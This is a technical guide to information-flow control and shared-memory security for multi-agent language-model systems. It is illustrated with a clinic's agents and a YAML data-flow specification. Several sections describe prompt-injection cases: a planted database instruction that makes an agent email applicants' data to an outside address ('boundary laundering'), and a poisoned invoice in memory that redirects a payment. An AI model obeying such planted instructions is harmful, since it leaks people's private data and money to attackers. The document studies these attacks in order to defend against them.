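If everything in a context affects the label of the output, it helps to keep restricted data out of the context. FIDES gives the conversation a label that combines the labels of everything in it. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool. FIDES then fills in the value and checks its label against the tool's policy.

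Sometimes the agent needs information from a variable's contents. FIDES can send a question about them to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. FIDES stores the answer in a separate variable, with a label that includes the answer's type.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with malicious instructions hidden in some of the data. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. Compared with a basic agent under the same kind of policy, it completed 8 percent more tasks with GPT-4o and 16 percent more with OpenAI's o1. With the policy checks turned off, it completed 6.3 percent fewer tasks than the basic agent, which shows that hiding data itself lowers performance somewhat.

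FIDES tracks what the data contains, but an agent's choices can also give information away. If the clinical agent opens the mental health nurse's calendar only for patients with depression, anyone who can read the calendar's access log learns something about Ana, even though no call contains her diagnosis. Costa and colleagues deliberately leave such flows uncovered, because stopping them would mean forbidding almost any call that writes to a less restricted place after the agent has read something secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which gives a formal account of labels in agent programs, points out that ignoring these flows is riskiest where data can easily become a decision. This is common in agents. The calculus does track these flows. Because language models are random, its guarantee is about the probabilities of outputs, and it does not cover what an observer could learn from whether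 a program finishes.

CaMeL, another design from 2025, separates planning from data more strictly. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short Python program to carry it out. An interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model handles any text that needs reading. Because the planning model never receives what the tools return, an instruction hidden in an email can change a value in the program but can't add a step to it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and that a policy written in code checks those tags at each tool call.

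### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

These protections don't automatically extend to a team of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. A user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' data from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to also send everything to an outside address. The orchestrator had the data summarised and put the summary in its message to the notification agent.

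The database agent and the orchestrator did not change their plans, because their planning models never received the data. But the notification agent treated the orchestrator's whole message as its user's request. Its planning model read the planted instruction, added an email to its program, and sent the applicants' details to the outside address, even though every agent had followed its own rules. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

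They also prove that in any hierarchy of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data, some request will make an agent's instructions depend on that data, even if every agent is secure on its own. The proof assumes only that agents can return a tool's result and pass it on in a later call.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and the other carries values from tools, which the planner can use by name but can't read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their tags when they pass to the next agent.

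The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL alone, and none with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that cleverer ones might. The demonstration and the proof are therefore stronger arguments for the second channel than the drop from 0.2 percent to zero.

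On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark in which an orchestrator delegates to four specialists, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Adding the second channel lowered it by only another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

The tests showed that untrusted data couldn't change the agents' plans, but they used no secrecy policies, so they did not test how well the tags would keep Ana's diagnosis from the scheduling agent. The agents also called one another directly and had no common memory. With a shared pool, if the clinical agent saves a tagged value and the pool stores only the text, the next reader gets it without its restrictions. The pool has to save the label with the entry, return both together, and prevent agents from editing the label.

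### Carrying labels from one request to the next

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, does this for a single agent with a lasting memory. In their example, a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user makes a harmless-looking request, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday", and the agent uses the stored number as the destination for the payment.

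SPA makes a complete plan before any tool runs, then checks every flow in the plan against the labels. It saves each result with its label. On later requests, the planning model sees only a description of the saved item, such as "invoice details", and the format of the data. If the plan uses the item, the software fetches the value and restores its label. SPA also covers the nurse's calendar problem, because every step that follows from a condition that depends on secret data inherits the restriction.

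Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version of it in which the user makes several related requests in a row. All runs used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. The table compares SPA with and without its label checks.

| Test | Tasks completed without labels | Tasks completed with labels | Attacks that succeeded without labels | Attacks that succeeded with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
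| Several requests in a row | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The labels reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and prevented very few attacks, because planning in advance had already stopped almost all of them. This isn't quite a fair test of the labels, since Girrens and Wang say their attack only weakly tests poisoned data that sits in memory before taking effect. The loss of completed tasks is still large. It came mostly from the trust rule, which rejected plans that passed a tool's result to an action requiring trusted input, as much legitimate office work does.

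When a needed item was in the memory store, later plans retrieved it 89.9 percent of the time with labels and 95.4 percent without, even though the planning model never saw its contents. The clinic could use the same arrangement. An agent planning Ana's booking needs to know that a visit length exists and is a number of minutes. The software can supply the value when the booking tool runs.

### Reading untrusted text in a temporary branch

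A fixed plan suits a booking, but some tasks require an agent to read something before deciding what to do. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) handles such tasks with temporary branches. Before the agent reads an untrusted page, the software copies its conversation into a branch with the same label. The branch reads the page and picks up the stricter label. It then returns a few values in a format that the original agent fixed in advance, and the software discards the rest.

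The clinic's intake agent could read a stranger's message this way. The branch might return a patient number and one choice from "book", "cancel" and "ask about a bill", so instructions hidden in the message would never enter the main conversation.

They could still make the branch return the wrong choice. Kravchenko and colleagues stress that checking a value's format doesn't make it true or less secret. Somebody must separately decide which returned values the main agent may trust and who may read them. Discarding a branch doesn't undo what it did. Anything it wrote to the clinic's pool is still there, so a branch that reads untrusted text should have no write access.

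APPA also handles tools that read and send in one step. Suppose a single call fetches Ana's record and emails it to her insurer. A check on what the agent has read so far would find nothing wrong, because the agent hasn't read the record yet. APPA works out what the label would be after the read and checks the recipient against that label.

On two benchmarks, with three models, APPA let through none of the attacks in 1,320 runs and completed between 64 and 91 percent of the tasks, depending on the benchmark and model. Task completion depended largely on the ability to continue after a block. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88 percent of a set of simulated corporate jobs with the full system, 56.5 percent without branches, and 35 percent when the software no longer suggested permitted ways around a block.

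Kravchenko and colleagues also report much better results for APPA than for FIDES, but they wrote the FIDES policies themselves, and those policies didn't cover several of the constraints that the corporate jobs tested. In tasks with poisoned memory, not checking what passed from memory to the user made the system more useful but also more dangerous. A version of FIDES without that check completed all 150 tasks under ordinary prompts, compared with 71 for APPA, but it let through 103 of 150 attacks when the prompts encouraged the agents to follow instructions they found in the data.

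### Enforcing the rule inside the database

The clinic could also have its database track data through queries. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) call this data flow control in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*. Ordinary access control decides whether an agent may query a table, while data flow control also considers which rows contributed to each row of the answer.

For example, the clinic could require each row of a query result to come from only one patient. Whenever an agent queried the records, the database would add a count of the patients behind each row and drop any row with more than one. The database could then never combine Ana's and Ben's data in one average or summary. Summers and colleagues use a rule of the same form to prevent school statistics from combining ethnic groups. Another of their rules marks user-written text as unsanitised and drops any row that depends on it, so hidden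 instructions never reach the agent.

Their prototype rewrites each query to include the check. In early tests on standard database queries with one simple policy, this added almost no time to most queries. Methods that first recorded the full origin of every row added at least ten times as much time. The database applies the rule whatever an agent remembers or decides, which makes this approach attractive for a pool that many agents use. But the database can't track a row once it enters an agent's context. If the scheduling agent reads one row about Ana and another about Ben and writes a sentence about both, the database can't check that sentence against the rule, so the clinic would still need labels outside the database.

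### Label creep

Labels only get stricter as data combines, so they tend to spread until they block useful work, a problem called label creep. Kravchenko and colleagues calculate that a label can tighten at most r + k − 1 times in one conversation, where r is the number of possible readers and k is the number of levels of trust. For one patient's data at the clinic, with four agents and two levels of trust, the limit is five. Once a label has tightened that many times, nobody may read anything the agent writes, and no protected action may use it.

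Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a study from November 2026, simulated how creep depends on the way agents are connected. The simulation contains no language model. It generates random tasks, mostly of 20 tool calls that depend on one another, and divides the calls among agents, usually five. It makes some strict assumptions:

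- Some tool calls bring in sensitive data, and every other call starts out harmless.
- An agent becomes sensitive when it receives sensitive context, even if it only forwards that context to someone else.
- A sensitive agent stays sensitive for the rest of the task.
- Nothing can release data or remove a label.

The researchers measured lost utility as the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran in a sensitive context. This is a proxy for the real loss, since a policy might allow many of those calls.

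Layouts with denser links between agents lost less utility. Across nine layouts, the rank correlation between link density and lost utility was −0.96, where −1 would mean that every denser layout lost less than every sparser one. Sparser layouts lost more because agents without a direct link send messages through other agents, each of which becomes sensitive. With four sensitive calls, a star, in which everything goes through a central orchestrator, lost about five points more than the ideal layout, which links exactly the agents that need each other's results. A ring lost about three points more than the ideal.

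Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the loss. Spreading the work over more agents did too, but the number of links to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents.

None of this removed the loss. Four sensitive calls out of 20 already account for a 20 percent loss, and any call that depends on them adds to it. The star's layout adds only five points, so at least four-fifths of its total loss would remain under the ideal layout. The clinic has the same problem on a small scale. A direct link from the clinical agent to the scheduling agent keeps the label from spreading to the other agents, but the visit length still comes from the diagnosis, so only a release rule can let it pass to the scheduling agent.

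The correlation seems to contradict the finding of Liu and colleagues that dense networks often leak more, but only their test included an attacker. The attacker questioned another agent, and every link or short path improved its chances of extracting information. In the simulation, agents send one another only what the task requires, and dense layouts do well because the data goes straight to the right recipient. An additional link can therefore keep data from passing through an honest intermediary, but it can also give a dishonest agent another agent to question.

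Both findings favour direct links for the flows the work needs and no others. For the clinic, that means five one-way links, each limited to the fields in the matrix. It should be wary of sending everything through an orchestrator. Suppose it did, and added the orchestrator to every set of readers. After the orchestrator had read Ana's symptoms and her insurance number, its context would have the label

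{intake, clinical, orchestrator} ∩ {intake, billing, orchestrator} = {intake, orchestrator}

It could then no longer tell the scheduling agent that Ana prefers mornings. If the clinic wants an orchestrator anyway, the orchestrator should pass Ana's data in variables it can't read, as in FIDES and multi-CaMeL, so that her preferred times reach the scheduling agent with their own label.

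## Writing the data-flow specification

The clinic now has a matrix of permitted fields, a store for each patient and labels that follow the data. If these decisions sit in a spreadsheet, a database setting and a developer's code, somebody will change one and forget the others. A data-flow specification puts all these decisions in one document that a program can read. It lists the stores, the permitted flows and their conditions. A gate, which is a program between the agents and the stores, enforces the document and refuses any flow the document doesn't list.

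Bhattarai and Vu describe such a gate, in which the model can only propose actions from a fixed list. A checker that contains no language model decides whether the policy allows each action, and separate trusted software carries it out. A planted instruction can't change the decision, provided the checker has no bugs and every action goes through it. The guarantee covers only forbidden actions, so an agent with permission to text Ana can still text her the wrong time.

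### What the document has to contain

| Part | What it settles | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principals | Who may make requests, and how the gate verifies them | An agent calls itself "clinical" and gets the diagnosis |
| Stores | Every store, with its owner, writers and readers | The diagnosis travels over a task board that nobody listed |
| Entry schema | Owner, subject, purpose, scope, label, sources, time written and expiry | The billing agent files Ben's claim under Ana's policy number |
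| Permitted flows | Which field goes to whom, for what purpose and under what condition | The visit length arrives with the symptoms attached |
| Transformations | What each derived item comes from, and the label it gets | A note about Ana's mood escapes the limits on her diagnosis |
| Release rules | Which restricted facts may go out in a limited form, and who approves this | The scheduling agent can't get the visit length at all |
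| Conflicts | Which of two entries counts | Ana's reminder goes to her old number |
| Retention | When entries expire, and what else goes with them | A summary keeps a fact that Ana asked the clinic to delete |
| Logging | What the gate records about each decision | Nobody can find out why Ana got a visit at half past eleven |
| Refusals | What happens after a "no" | The gate crashes and lets the request through |

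An agent must not be able to choose its own identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists standards that could help. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and OAuth issues tokens that grant limited rights. The clinic could use them to give each session a signed token that names one agent, one patient and one task.

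People are principals too. In a medical example from *GateMem*, a family member may know the practical details of an appointment but not the lab results. Permissions can also change during the benchmark's conversations. If Ana tells the intake agent that her sister may have her appointment times, the clinic needs a place to record that permission, or it will exist only in a transcript.

The entry formats proposed in research are close to what the clinic needs. *MAP-Graph* (2026) gives each entry an identifier, its content, an owner, a visibility setting, links to its sources, an optional trust label and other metadata. The owner is an agent, and so is the writer in the version by Margalit and colleagues. Neither format has a separate field for the patient the entry is about. The clinic has to add this subject field because the intake agent writes for both Ana and Ben. It also has to add a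 field for purpose.

The gate should fill in these details itself. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) records where a value came from at points the enforcement software controls, and doesn't base firm decisions on an agent's own claims about sources. If a contacts lookup returns a phone number, the software can match that number when it later appears in a calendar note or an email, even if a different agent wrote it. Matching works well for phone and policy numbers but would probably do worse with "low mood" once a model had rephrased it, so the clinic still needs labels for such text.

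Rules about derived data should hold whatever form the data takes. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) argues that the same policy should apply whether information moves through a database query, a Python program, a file or a prompt. It suggests checking the policy at tool calls, prompt construction, memory updates, file writes and network calls. At the clinic, this means the diagnosis stays restricted even after the clinical agent exports it to a file.

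The policy language that Summers and colleagues designed for databases can refuse a request by stopping the whole query or by dropping only the offending rows. Dropping rows works for a list of free slots. But if the billing agent asks for the total of all unpaid claims, a dropped row makes the total too low with no sign that anything is missing, so the gate should stop that query.

The default matters as much as any single rule. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) reports that the Agent Data Handling Policy, a format for declaring how agents treat data, uses permissive defaults and lets people opt out of uses such as training. A missing rule leaves a flow open under a permissive default, whereas under the clinic's default it blocks a flow, which the staff will soon notice.

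### The clinic's document

The durations below are invented, and each name under `readers` has its purpose beside it.

```yaml
version: 7
default: deny
approved_by: practice_manager
principals:
  agents: [intake, clinical, scheduling, billing]
  identity: signed_session_token   # one agent, one patient, one task
stores:
  patient_record: {owner: practice_manager, one_per: patient, access: by_field}
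  session_files: {owner: developer, one_per: session, access: same_session, keep: session}
  booking_tool: {owner: practice_manager, writers: [scheduling],
                 readers: {scheduling: book}, shows: free_slots, keep: 1y}
  error_log: {owner: developer, writers: [software], readers: {}, holds: error_codes, keep: 90d}
  decision_log: {owner: privacy_officer, writers: [gate], readers: {}, keep: 1y}
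entry:
  set_by_agent: [value]
  set_by_gate: [id, owner, subject, purpose, scope, label, sources, written_at, expires_at]
fields:   # a writer may reread its own field
  contact: {type: phone_or_email, writer: intake, readers: {scheduling: book, billing: claim}}
  preferred_times: {type: time_ranges, writer: intake, readers: {scheduling: book}}
  symptoms: {type: text, writer: intake, readers: {clinical: assess}}
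  diagnosis: {type: diagnosis_code, writer: clinical, made_from: [symptoms], readers: {}}
  visit_length: {type: minutes, writer: clinical, made_from: [symptoms, diagnosis],
                 readers: {scheduling: book}}
  procedure_code: {type: billing_code, writer: clinical, made_from: [symptoms, diagnosis],
                   readers: {billing: claim}}
  insurance_number: {type: policy_number, writer: intake, readers: {billing: claim}}
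conditions:
  always: subject == session.patient and now < expires_at
  assess: visit_open
  book: booking_request_open
  claim: claim_open
releases:
  visit_length: {values: [15, 30, 45, 60], per_visit: 1, if_missing: 30, approved_by: practice_manager}
  procedure_code: {values: clinic_code_list, per_visit: 1, approved_by: practice_manager}
exceptions:
  - {via: symptoms, to: clinical, may_carry: [contact, preferred_times, insurance_number],
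     approved_by: practice_manager}
outside:
  patient: {from: scheduling, gets: [visit_time], sent_to: contact}
  insurer: {from: billing, gets: [insurance_number, procedure_code], sent_to: claims_portal}
conflicts: {new_value: replaces_old, old_value: hidden_then_deleted_after_30d, before_booking: reread}
retention: {preferred_times: 180d, other_fields: 10y, on_delete: copies_and_derived_entries}
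log: [time, agent, patient, task, field, decision, rule]   # never the value
on_refusal: {reply: not_available, suggest: permitted_fields, escalate_to: practice_manager,
             if_gate_fails: deny}
```

This document lists five stores, down from eight in the first inventory. The clinic has dropped the search index because agents now fetch fields by name, and the task board and nightly summaries because nothing in the matrix requires them. The intake transcripts and the code container have become session files, which disappear when the session ends. The decision log is new, and no agent may read it. It omits the values that agents read, since including them would make it another copy of the records.

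An agent supplies only the value of an entry. The gate takes the subject and purpose from the session token, works out the label from `made_from`, and looks up the expiry date under `retention`. The gate therefore records Ben as the subject of his remark about mornings, even if the model doesn't name him.

The visit length and the procedure code both derive from clinical data, so each has a release rule. The `outside` section covers people and companies that never read from or write to the store. Without it, the billing agent could hold exactly the right fields and still send them to the wrong person or company.

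### Three requests

The scheduling agent asks for Ana's visit length. Its token contains the agent's name, Ana's name and the task `book`. The gate finds that the scheduling agent is listed as a reader of `visit_length` for the same purpose, and confirms that Ana has an open booking request. The entry is about Ana and hasn't expired. Its value is 45, one of the four the release rule allows, so the gate returns it and logs the decision.

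Next, the billing agent asks for Ana's diagnosis while it prepares a claim. No rule forbids this, but the diagnosis has no readers other than its writer, so the gate refuses by default. The gate replies that `procedure_code` is available for claims, so the agent has a permitted way to continue. The agent might ask the clinical agent for the diagnosis instead, but that message also has to pass through the gate, and no listed flow carries the diagnosis to billing. If the insurer requires the diagnosis, the practice manager has to change the document.

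In the last request, the clinical agent asks for a summary of Ana's case during Ben's visit, perhaps because a similar case might help it with Ben. The agent may read Ana's symptoms when it works for Ana, but its token now names Ben, so the `always` condition fails. The gate returns the same "not available" that it returns for an unknown name, so the agent doesn't learn whether Ana is a patient. A summary also isn't one of the seven fields. Even in a session for Ana, no agent could read a summary of her whole record, because no agent may read all seven fields.

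### Checks before any agent runs

A program can find many mistakes in the document without starting an agent. Two of the checks are simple searches, one for stores without an owner and one for readers without a purpose. The first inventory would have failed the owner check because nobody owned the nightly summaries or the error log. The intake agent's old access to the booking history would have failed the purpose check because none of the agent's work requires it.

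The third check looks for chains of permitted flows that deliver a forbidden field. Write fields(a) for the fields that agent a may read or write. What could reach it at worst is

reach(a) = fields(a) ∪ reach(b), for every agent b with a permitted flow to a

This assumes that an agent might copy anything it has received into anything it writes. The result for the clinic's five flows is as follows.

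| Agent | Fields it may have | Forbidden fields that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | 4 | None |
| Clinical | 4 | Contact details, preferred times, insurance number |
| Scheduling | 3 | Symptoms, diagnosis, procedure code, insurance number |
| Billing | 3 | Preferred times, symptoms, diagnosis, visit length |

The checker therefore reports 11 forbidden deliveries, although each individual flow is on the list. If a developer lets the intake agent read the booking history again, the count rises to 14, because everything can then return to the intake agent as well.

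The field types narrow this down. Only `symptoms` accepts free text, so the checker can assume that every other field carries only its own value and what `made_from` names. That removes two deliveries, the procedure code to scheduling and the visit length to billing. Six of the remaining nine go through `visit_length` or `procedure_code`, which the release rules limit to one of four numbers and one listed code, respectively. The last three go to the clinical agent through the symptoms text, where Ana may type her phone number or policy number. The practice manager has accepted these under `exceptions`, which seems reasonable because that agent already knows Ana's diagnosis. The types don't prevent every leak, though, since an email address has room for a hidden word.

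To check that each patient's information stays separate, the program repeats the search, treating each agent-patient pair as a separate reader. The `always` condition removes every flow between Ana's side and Ben's in the patient records. The booking tool is the one store both patients share, and it shows only free slots.

Rules can also be too strict to work. *AgentCap* (2026) has a static analyser that finds permissions no agent could use because other rules block them. If somebody deleted the release rule for `visit_length`, the document would still list the scheduling agent as a reader, but the computed label would let only the clinical agent read it. Such an analyser could report the contradiction before Ana tried to book. *AgentCap* also lets developers declare which permissions a legitimate task needs, and only the analyser uses those declarations.

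Searching a graph is enough for rules that never change, but not when a permission depends on what an agent has already read, as in a Chinese Wall policy. *Tether* (2026) can prove that such a policy holds for every sequence of actions, however long. One of its example queries is whether a policy keeps secret data out of the agent's context. A language model drafts the proof, and Lean, a proof checker, verifies it. Otherwise, the developer gets a counterexample, which is a sequence of actions that breaks the rule.

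All these checks examine the document, not the running system. MemClaw had sensible rules about which groups could read what, but one of its read paths did not enforce them.

### Which existing formats can hold it

The clinic's document uses a made-up format. Existing ones each cover part of it.

| Format | What it expresses well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent schemas | Agents, their prompts, tools and settings | Who may read which data |
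| Cedar and Rego | Who may do what to which resource, under what conditions | When to check, and what the agent has read before |
| MCP and A2A messages | How agents call tools and one another | What the recipient may do with the contents |
| Database flow policies | Which rows may contribute to a result | What a model does with the result |
| Datalog rules over an event log | Chains through several agents and tools | Influence that the log doesn't record |
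| Data-flow diagrams with LINDDUN | Threats to privacy that people should consider | Enforcement |

Agent schemas describe how to build a system. *Specification and Evaluation of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Härer, 2025) defines an agent schema in JSON with four parts: agent types, functions, agent configurations and model configurations. The schema can specify that a network-security agent runs a scan, saves the result to a file and compares it with an expected value. None of the four parts is for read permissions or labels, so the clinic could use such a schema to set up its agents but would need something else to limit what information passes between them.

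Cedar and Rego are general policy languages, and either could express most of the `fields` and `conditions` sections. A Cedar policy permits or forbids a principal to perform an action on a resource, and Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits. Microsoft points out that such engines have no model of how an agent works. The engines don't determine when to check a request, what information to collect first or how to carry out the decision.

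Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is meant to supply these missing pieces. It defines eight points where software can check a policy, including before and after each model call and each tool call. The policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate, and the specification covers what happens when the check fails. A tool can have a clearance, so a policy might stop an agent from posting to Slack after it has read a confidential document.

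Memory has no separate checkpoint. If the clinic's agents read the store through a tool, the tool checkpoints apply. If a framework inserts memories into the prompt automatically, only the check before the model call could catch them. Each check also runs independently, so the clinic's own software has to record what an agent has read and pass that record to each check.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) carries messages between agents. Booth and colleagues explain that MCP relies on OAuth and a related standard to establish identity and delegate rights. A token can show that the billing agent may call the records service, but it doesn't control where the billing agent sends the answer. Developers can add labels as metadata, but this only works if the receiving software checks for and enforces them.

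The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, defines hooks through which agent platforms can enforce policies. It is separate from Microsoft's specification, which has the same initials. The roadmap in OWASP's ACS repository lists "deny and modify operations" for A2A and MCP as a later stage. Until the protocols have these operations, a gate has to use its own methods to block or shorten a message.

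Database policies come closer to the clinic's rule about patients. *Environment Steering* (2026) uses them to check an agent's proposed inserts and updates, and the policies can refer to consent records, prompts or the current user. In one example, a policy compares the patient in the request with the private records the agent has read, and lets the agent reveal only that patient's data. According to the paper, such policies don't natively cover multi-step agent runs, what happens inside a language model, or tool calls with side effects.

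*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tracks information across several steps by recording which events led to which others. It writes policies in Datalog, a database language whose rules can refer to themselves. The clinic could write "an entry is clinical if it came from a clinical entry", and the rule would also cover a summary of a summary. This works only if the record is complete. If an agent passes information through a note in an unlisted store, the policy can't trace that information back to its source.

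A data-flow diagram shows people, programs and data stores, with arrows for the data that moves between them. In LINDDUN, a method from the Belgian university KU Leuven, a team searches the diagram for privacy threats such as linking records, identifying a person or detecting that a record exists. The team might notice that procedure codes and appointment lists together suggest a diagnosis, which none of the static checks would find. Somebody then has to turn the team's list of concerns into rules.

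Writing those rules takes time. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that hand-written gates move the bottleneck from the model to the person who maintains the policy. Some systems have a language model translate a written policy into rules. According to *NOMOS*, PolicyGuard then has a model enforce them, which reintroduces the uncertainty that a gate should remove. *NOMOS* uses a program to check the extracted rules before using them. The clinic can write its one page by hand. A hospital with hundreds of fields might want a model to write the draft, but a person should compare it with the policy, because rules can be consistent and still misstate what the hospital decided.

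### What OWASP and NIST recommend

OWASP (2025) published a list of ten main risks for agentic applications in December 2025, and two of them directly concern shared memory. The sixth is memory and context poisoning. The security company Aikido summarises the advice on memory as segmenting it, filtering data before storage, tracking provenance and expiring suspicious entries. Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of OWASP's, adds isolating memory between users and sessions and limiting its size. The seventh risk is insecure communication between agents, which includes shared memory as one of the channels agents use for messages.

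Nearly all of this advice fits in the clinic's document, but most of it is about planted entries. A clinic could follow it, segment its memory by patient, and still show Ana's diagnosis to the scheduling agent. AWS's guidance goes a little further, recommending that each agent have access only to the namespaces it needs and treating memory sharing by default as a mistake.

OWASP also offers Agent Memory Guard, software that screens every read and write. A policy file sets whether it allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks what it finds. In a benchmark, it caught 37 of 40 attacks and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*. Two of the missed attacks were access tokens slightly longer than the pattern allowed, and the third was a block of data just under the size limit.

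Fifteen samples are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A tool with an actual false-alarm rate of 18 percent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising none. The detectors look for planted instructions, secrets, personal data, tampering and unusual sizes. They do not check whether a particular agent is entitled to an entry, so the clinic could add the guard to its gate but not replace the gate with it.

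NIST has so far published more questions than answers. The draft paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a demonstration project. Its topics include linking an agent's actions to a user's identity and tracking the data behind an agent's decisions. Booth and colleagues also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the combined answer. The clinic has the same problem with procedure codes and appointments. The project does not cover retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from text it has looked up.

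*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST is also adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI. As of October 20, 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed multi-agent systems as a proposed use case. (A US executive order of September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) A clinic therefore can't yet get an official template for shared agent memory from NIST.

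### Tasks that nobody planned

A developer could object that agents are useful because nobody has to plan their steps. Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable". Ji and colleagues also accept that the minimum set of actions a request needs is often unknown in advance.

The objection is weaker against a list of flows than against a list of tasks. If Ana wants a visit that ends before her bus leaves, the scheduling agent can arrange it with the three fields it already has, even though nobody anticipated that request. The document blocks a task only when the task needs a flow it doesn't list. For example, if Ana asks the clinic to send her symptoms to a physiotherapist who isn't listed under `outside`, the gate blocks the transfer, even though she has every right to ask for it.

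One remedy is to grant permission for a single task. In *AgentCap*, a grant can specify the action, the resource, the permitted intentions, a budget and a lifetime. Other rules forbid certain combinations of permissions or limit how far one agent can delegate to another. The clinic could allow one message containing one field to be sent to one address within ten minutes. Somebody has to define each grant correctly under time pressure, and a short-lived grant may expire before a slow task finishes. The agent that benefits from a grant shouldn't be able to issue it, because the grant would then do little to restrict that agent.

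Templates need less attention from staff. The clinic could write one for referrals, with blanks for the patient and the recipient, and let an agent fill it in. Girrens and Wang go further and have a model write a new plan for each request. The plan may use only a few kinds of step, such as reading, extracting, branching, repeating, acting and reporting, and it can't contain arbitrary calculations. A checker can therefore decide whether the plan is safe without running it. The same rules apply to every task. The check can also reject legitimate plans.

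Human approval is the most flexible option, but it quickly becomes time-consuming. If the clinic had 40 visits a day and a person approved each of the seven reads between agents in each visit, the 280 decisions would take two hours and twenty minutes at half a minute each. Summers and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests and that few are qualified to judge them. OWASP reports that polished explanations have misled people into approving harmful actions. The approval screen should therefore show the information available to the gate (the field, the patient, the recipient and the purpose) instead of the agent's account of why it needs the data.

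An approval also needs to cover the specific action being taken. Zhou and Zhang's system, Prudentia, separates permission to trust some data from approval to perform an action. When the practice manager confirms that the physiotherapist's address is genuine, the manager has not yet approved sending Ana's symptoms there.

If the same approval comes up every week, the clinic should add the flow to the document. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) point out in *Agenra* that even a more generous rule can break something when using a permission also uses it up. Suppose version 8 lets the clinical agent release a provisional visit length before it has assessed the patient. This uses up the visit's only release, so the agent can't send the final length, and the scheduling agent books too short a visit for Ana.

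The system compares the old and new permissions and certifies revisions that keep existing workflows intact. Raising a quota or adding a grant at the end of the list passes automatically. The certificate assumes calls arrive one at a time and services return the same results under both versions. For the clinic, the simplest repair is to allow two releases per visit, which lets up to twice as much information through.

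## Testing the system, and tracing and removing what spread

A sound specification doesn't guarantee that the running system follows it. Developers therefore have to ask the system for information it should withhold and information it should provide, and count how often it gets each wrong.

### Probing as every agent, on every path

Developers can test permissions with the same markers they used to search for missed stores. This time they know the correct result of every read, because the specification defines it.

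1. Create two test patients and put a different marker in each of their fields. The visit length accepts only four values, so give the two patients different lengths.
2. Open a session as each agent for each patient, with the token that agent would really have.
3. In every session, try to read all seven fields of both patients.
4. Repeat this on every path to the data: by field name, by entry identifier, through an export, in session files and by asking another agent.
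5. Close the visit, the booking request and the claim, then try again.
6. Record each read as returned, refused or failed.

Looking up fields by name covers the matrix's 112 combinations for two patients. The specification permits 28 of these reads and forbids 84. In 14 of the permitted reads, an agent reads a field that another agent wrote, and these should fail once the visit, request or claim has closed. Added to the 84 forbidden reads, they bring the number the system should refuse to 98.

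The choice of tokens in step 2 affects what the test can show. When Margalit and colleagues tested direct lookups in MemClaw, they first used a token for the whole customer account. All 164 lookups of other agents' secrets succeeded, but that token is supposed to open everything, so this didn't test the agents' own permissions. They found the fault only when they repeated the lookup with tokens for single agents.

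The results give two rates:

leak rate = forbidden reads that returned the data / all forbidden reads

miss rate = permitted reads that did not return the data / all permitted reads

A useless system can have a perfect leak rate or a perfect miss rate. A gate that refuses every read has a leak rate of zero, and an open pool has a miss rate of zero. Combining the two rates into one error rate doesn't solve this, because the gate that refuses every read would be wrong in only 28 of 126 reads, or 22 percent.

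A failed run should not count toward either rate. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) describes benchmark runs in which the model server rejected every request. The benchmark reported no successful attacks, although it had tested nothing. If the scheduling agent crashes before it asks for Ana's diagnosis, the developers should run the probe again.

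### How many clean probes are enough

The gate contains no language model, so it should return the same result for the same request every time, and the developers can test it by trying every combination once. They have to test the agents on a sample of runs, because the clinical agent may leave the diagnosis out of a message in one run and mention it in the next.

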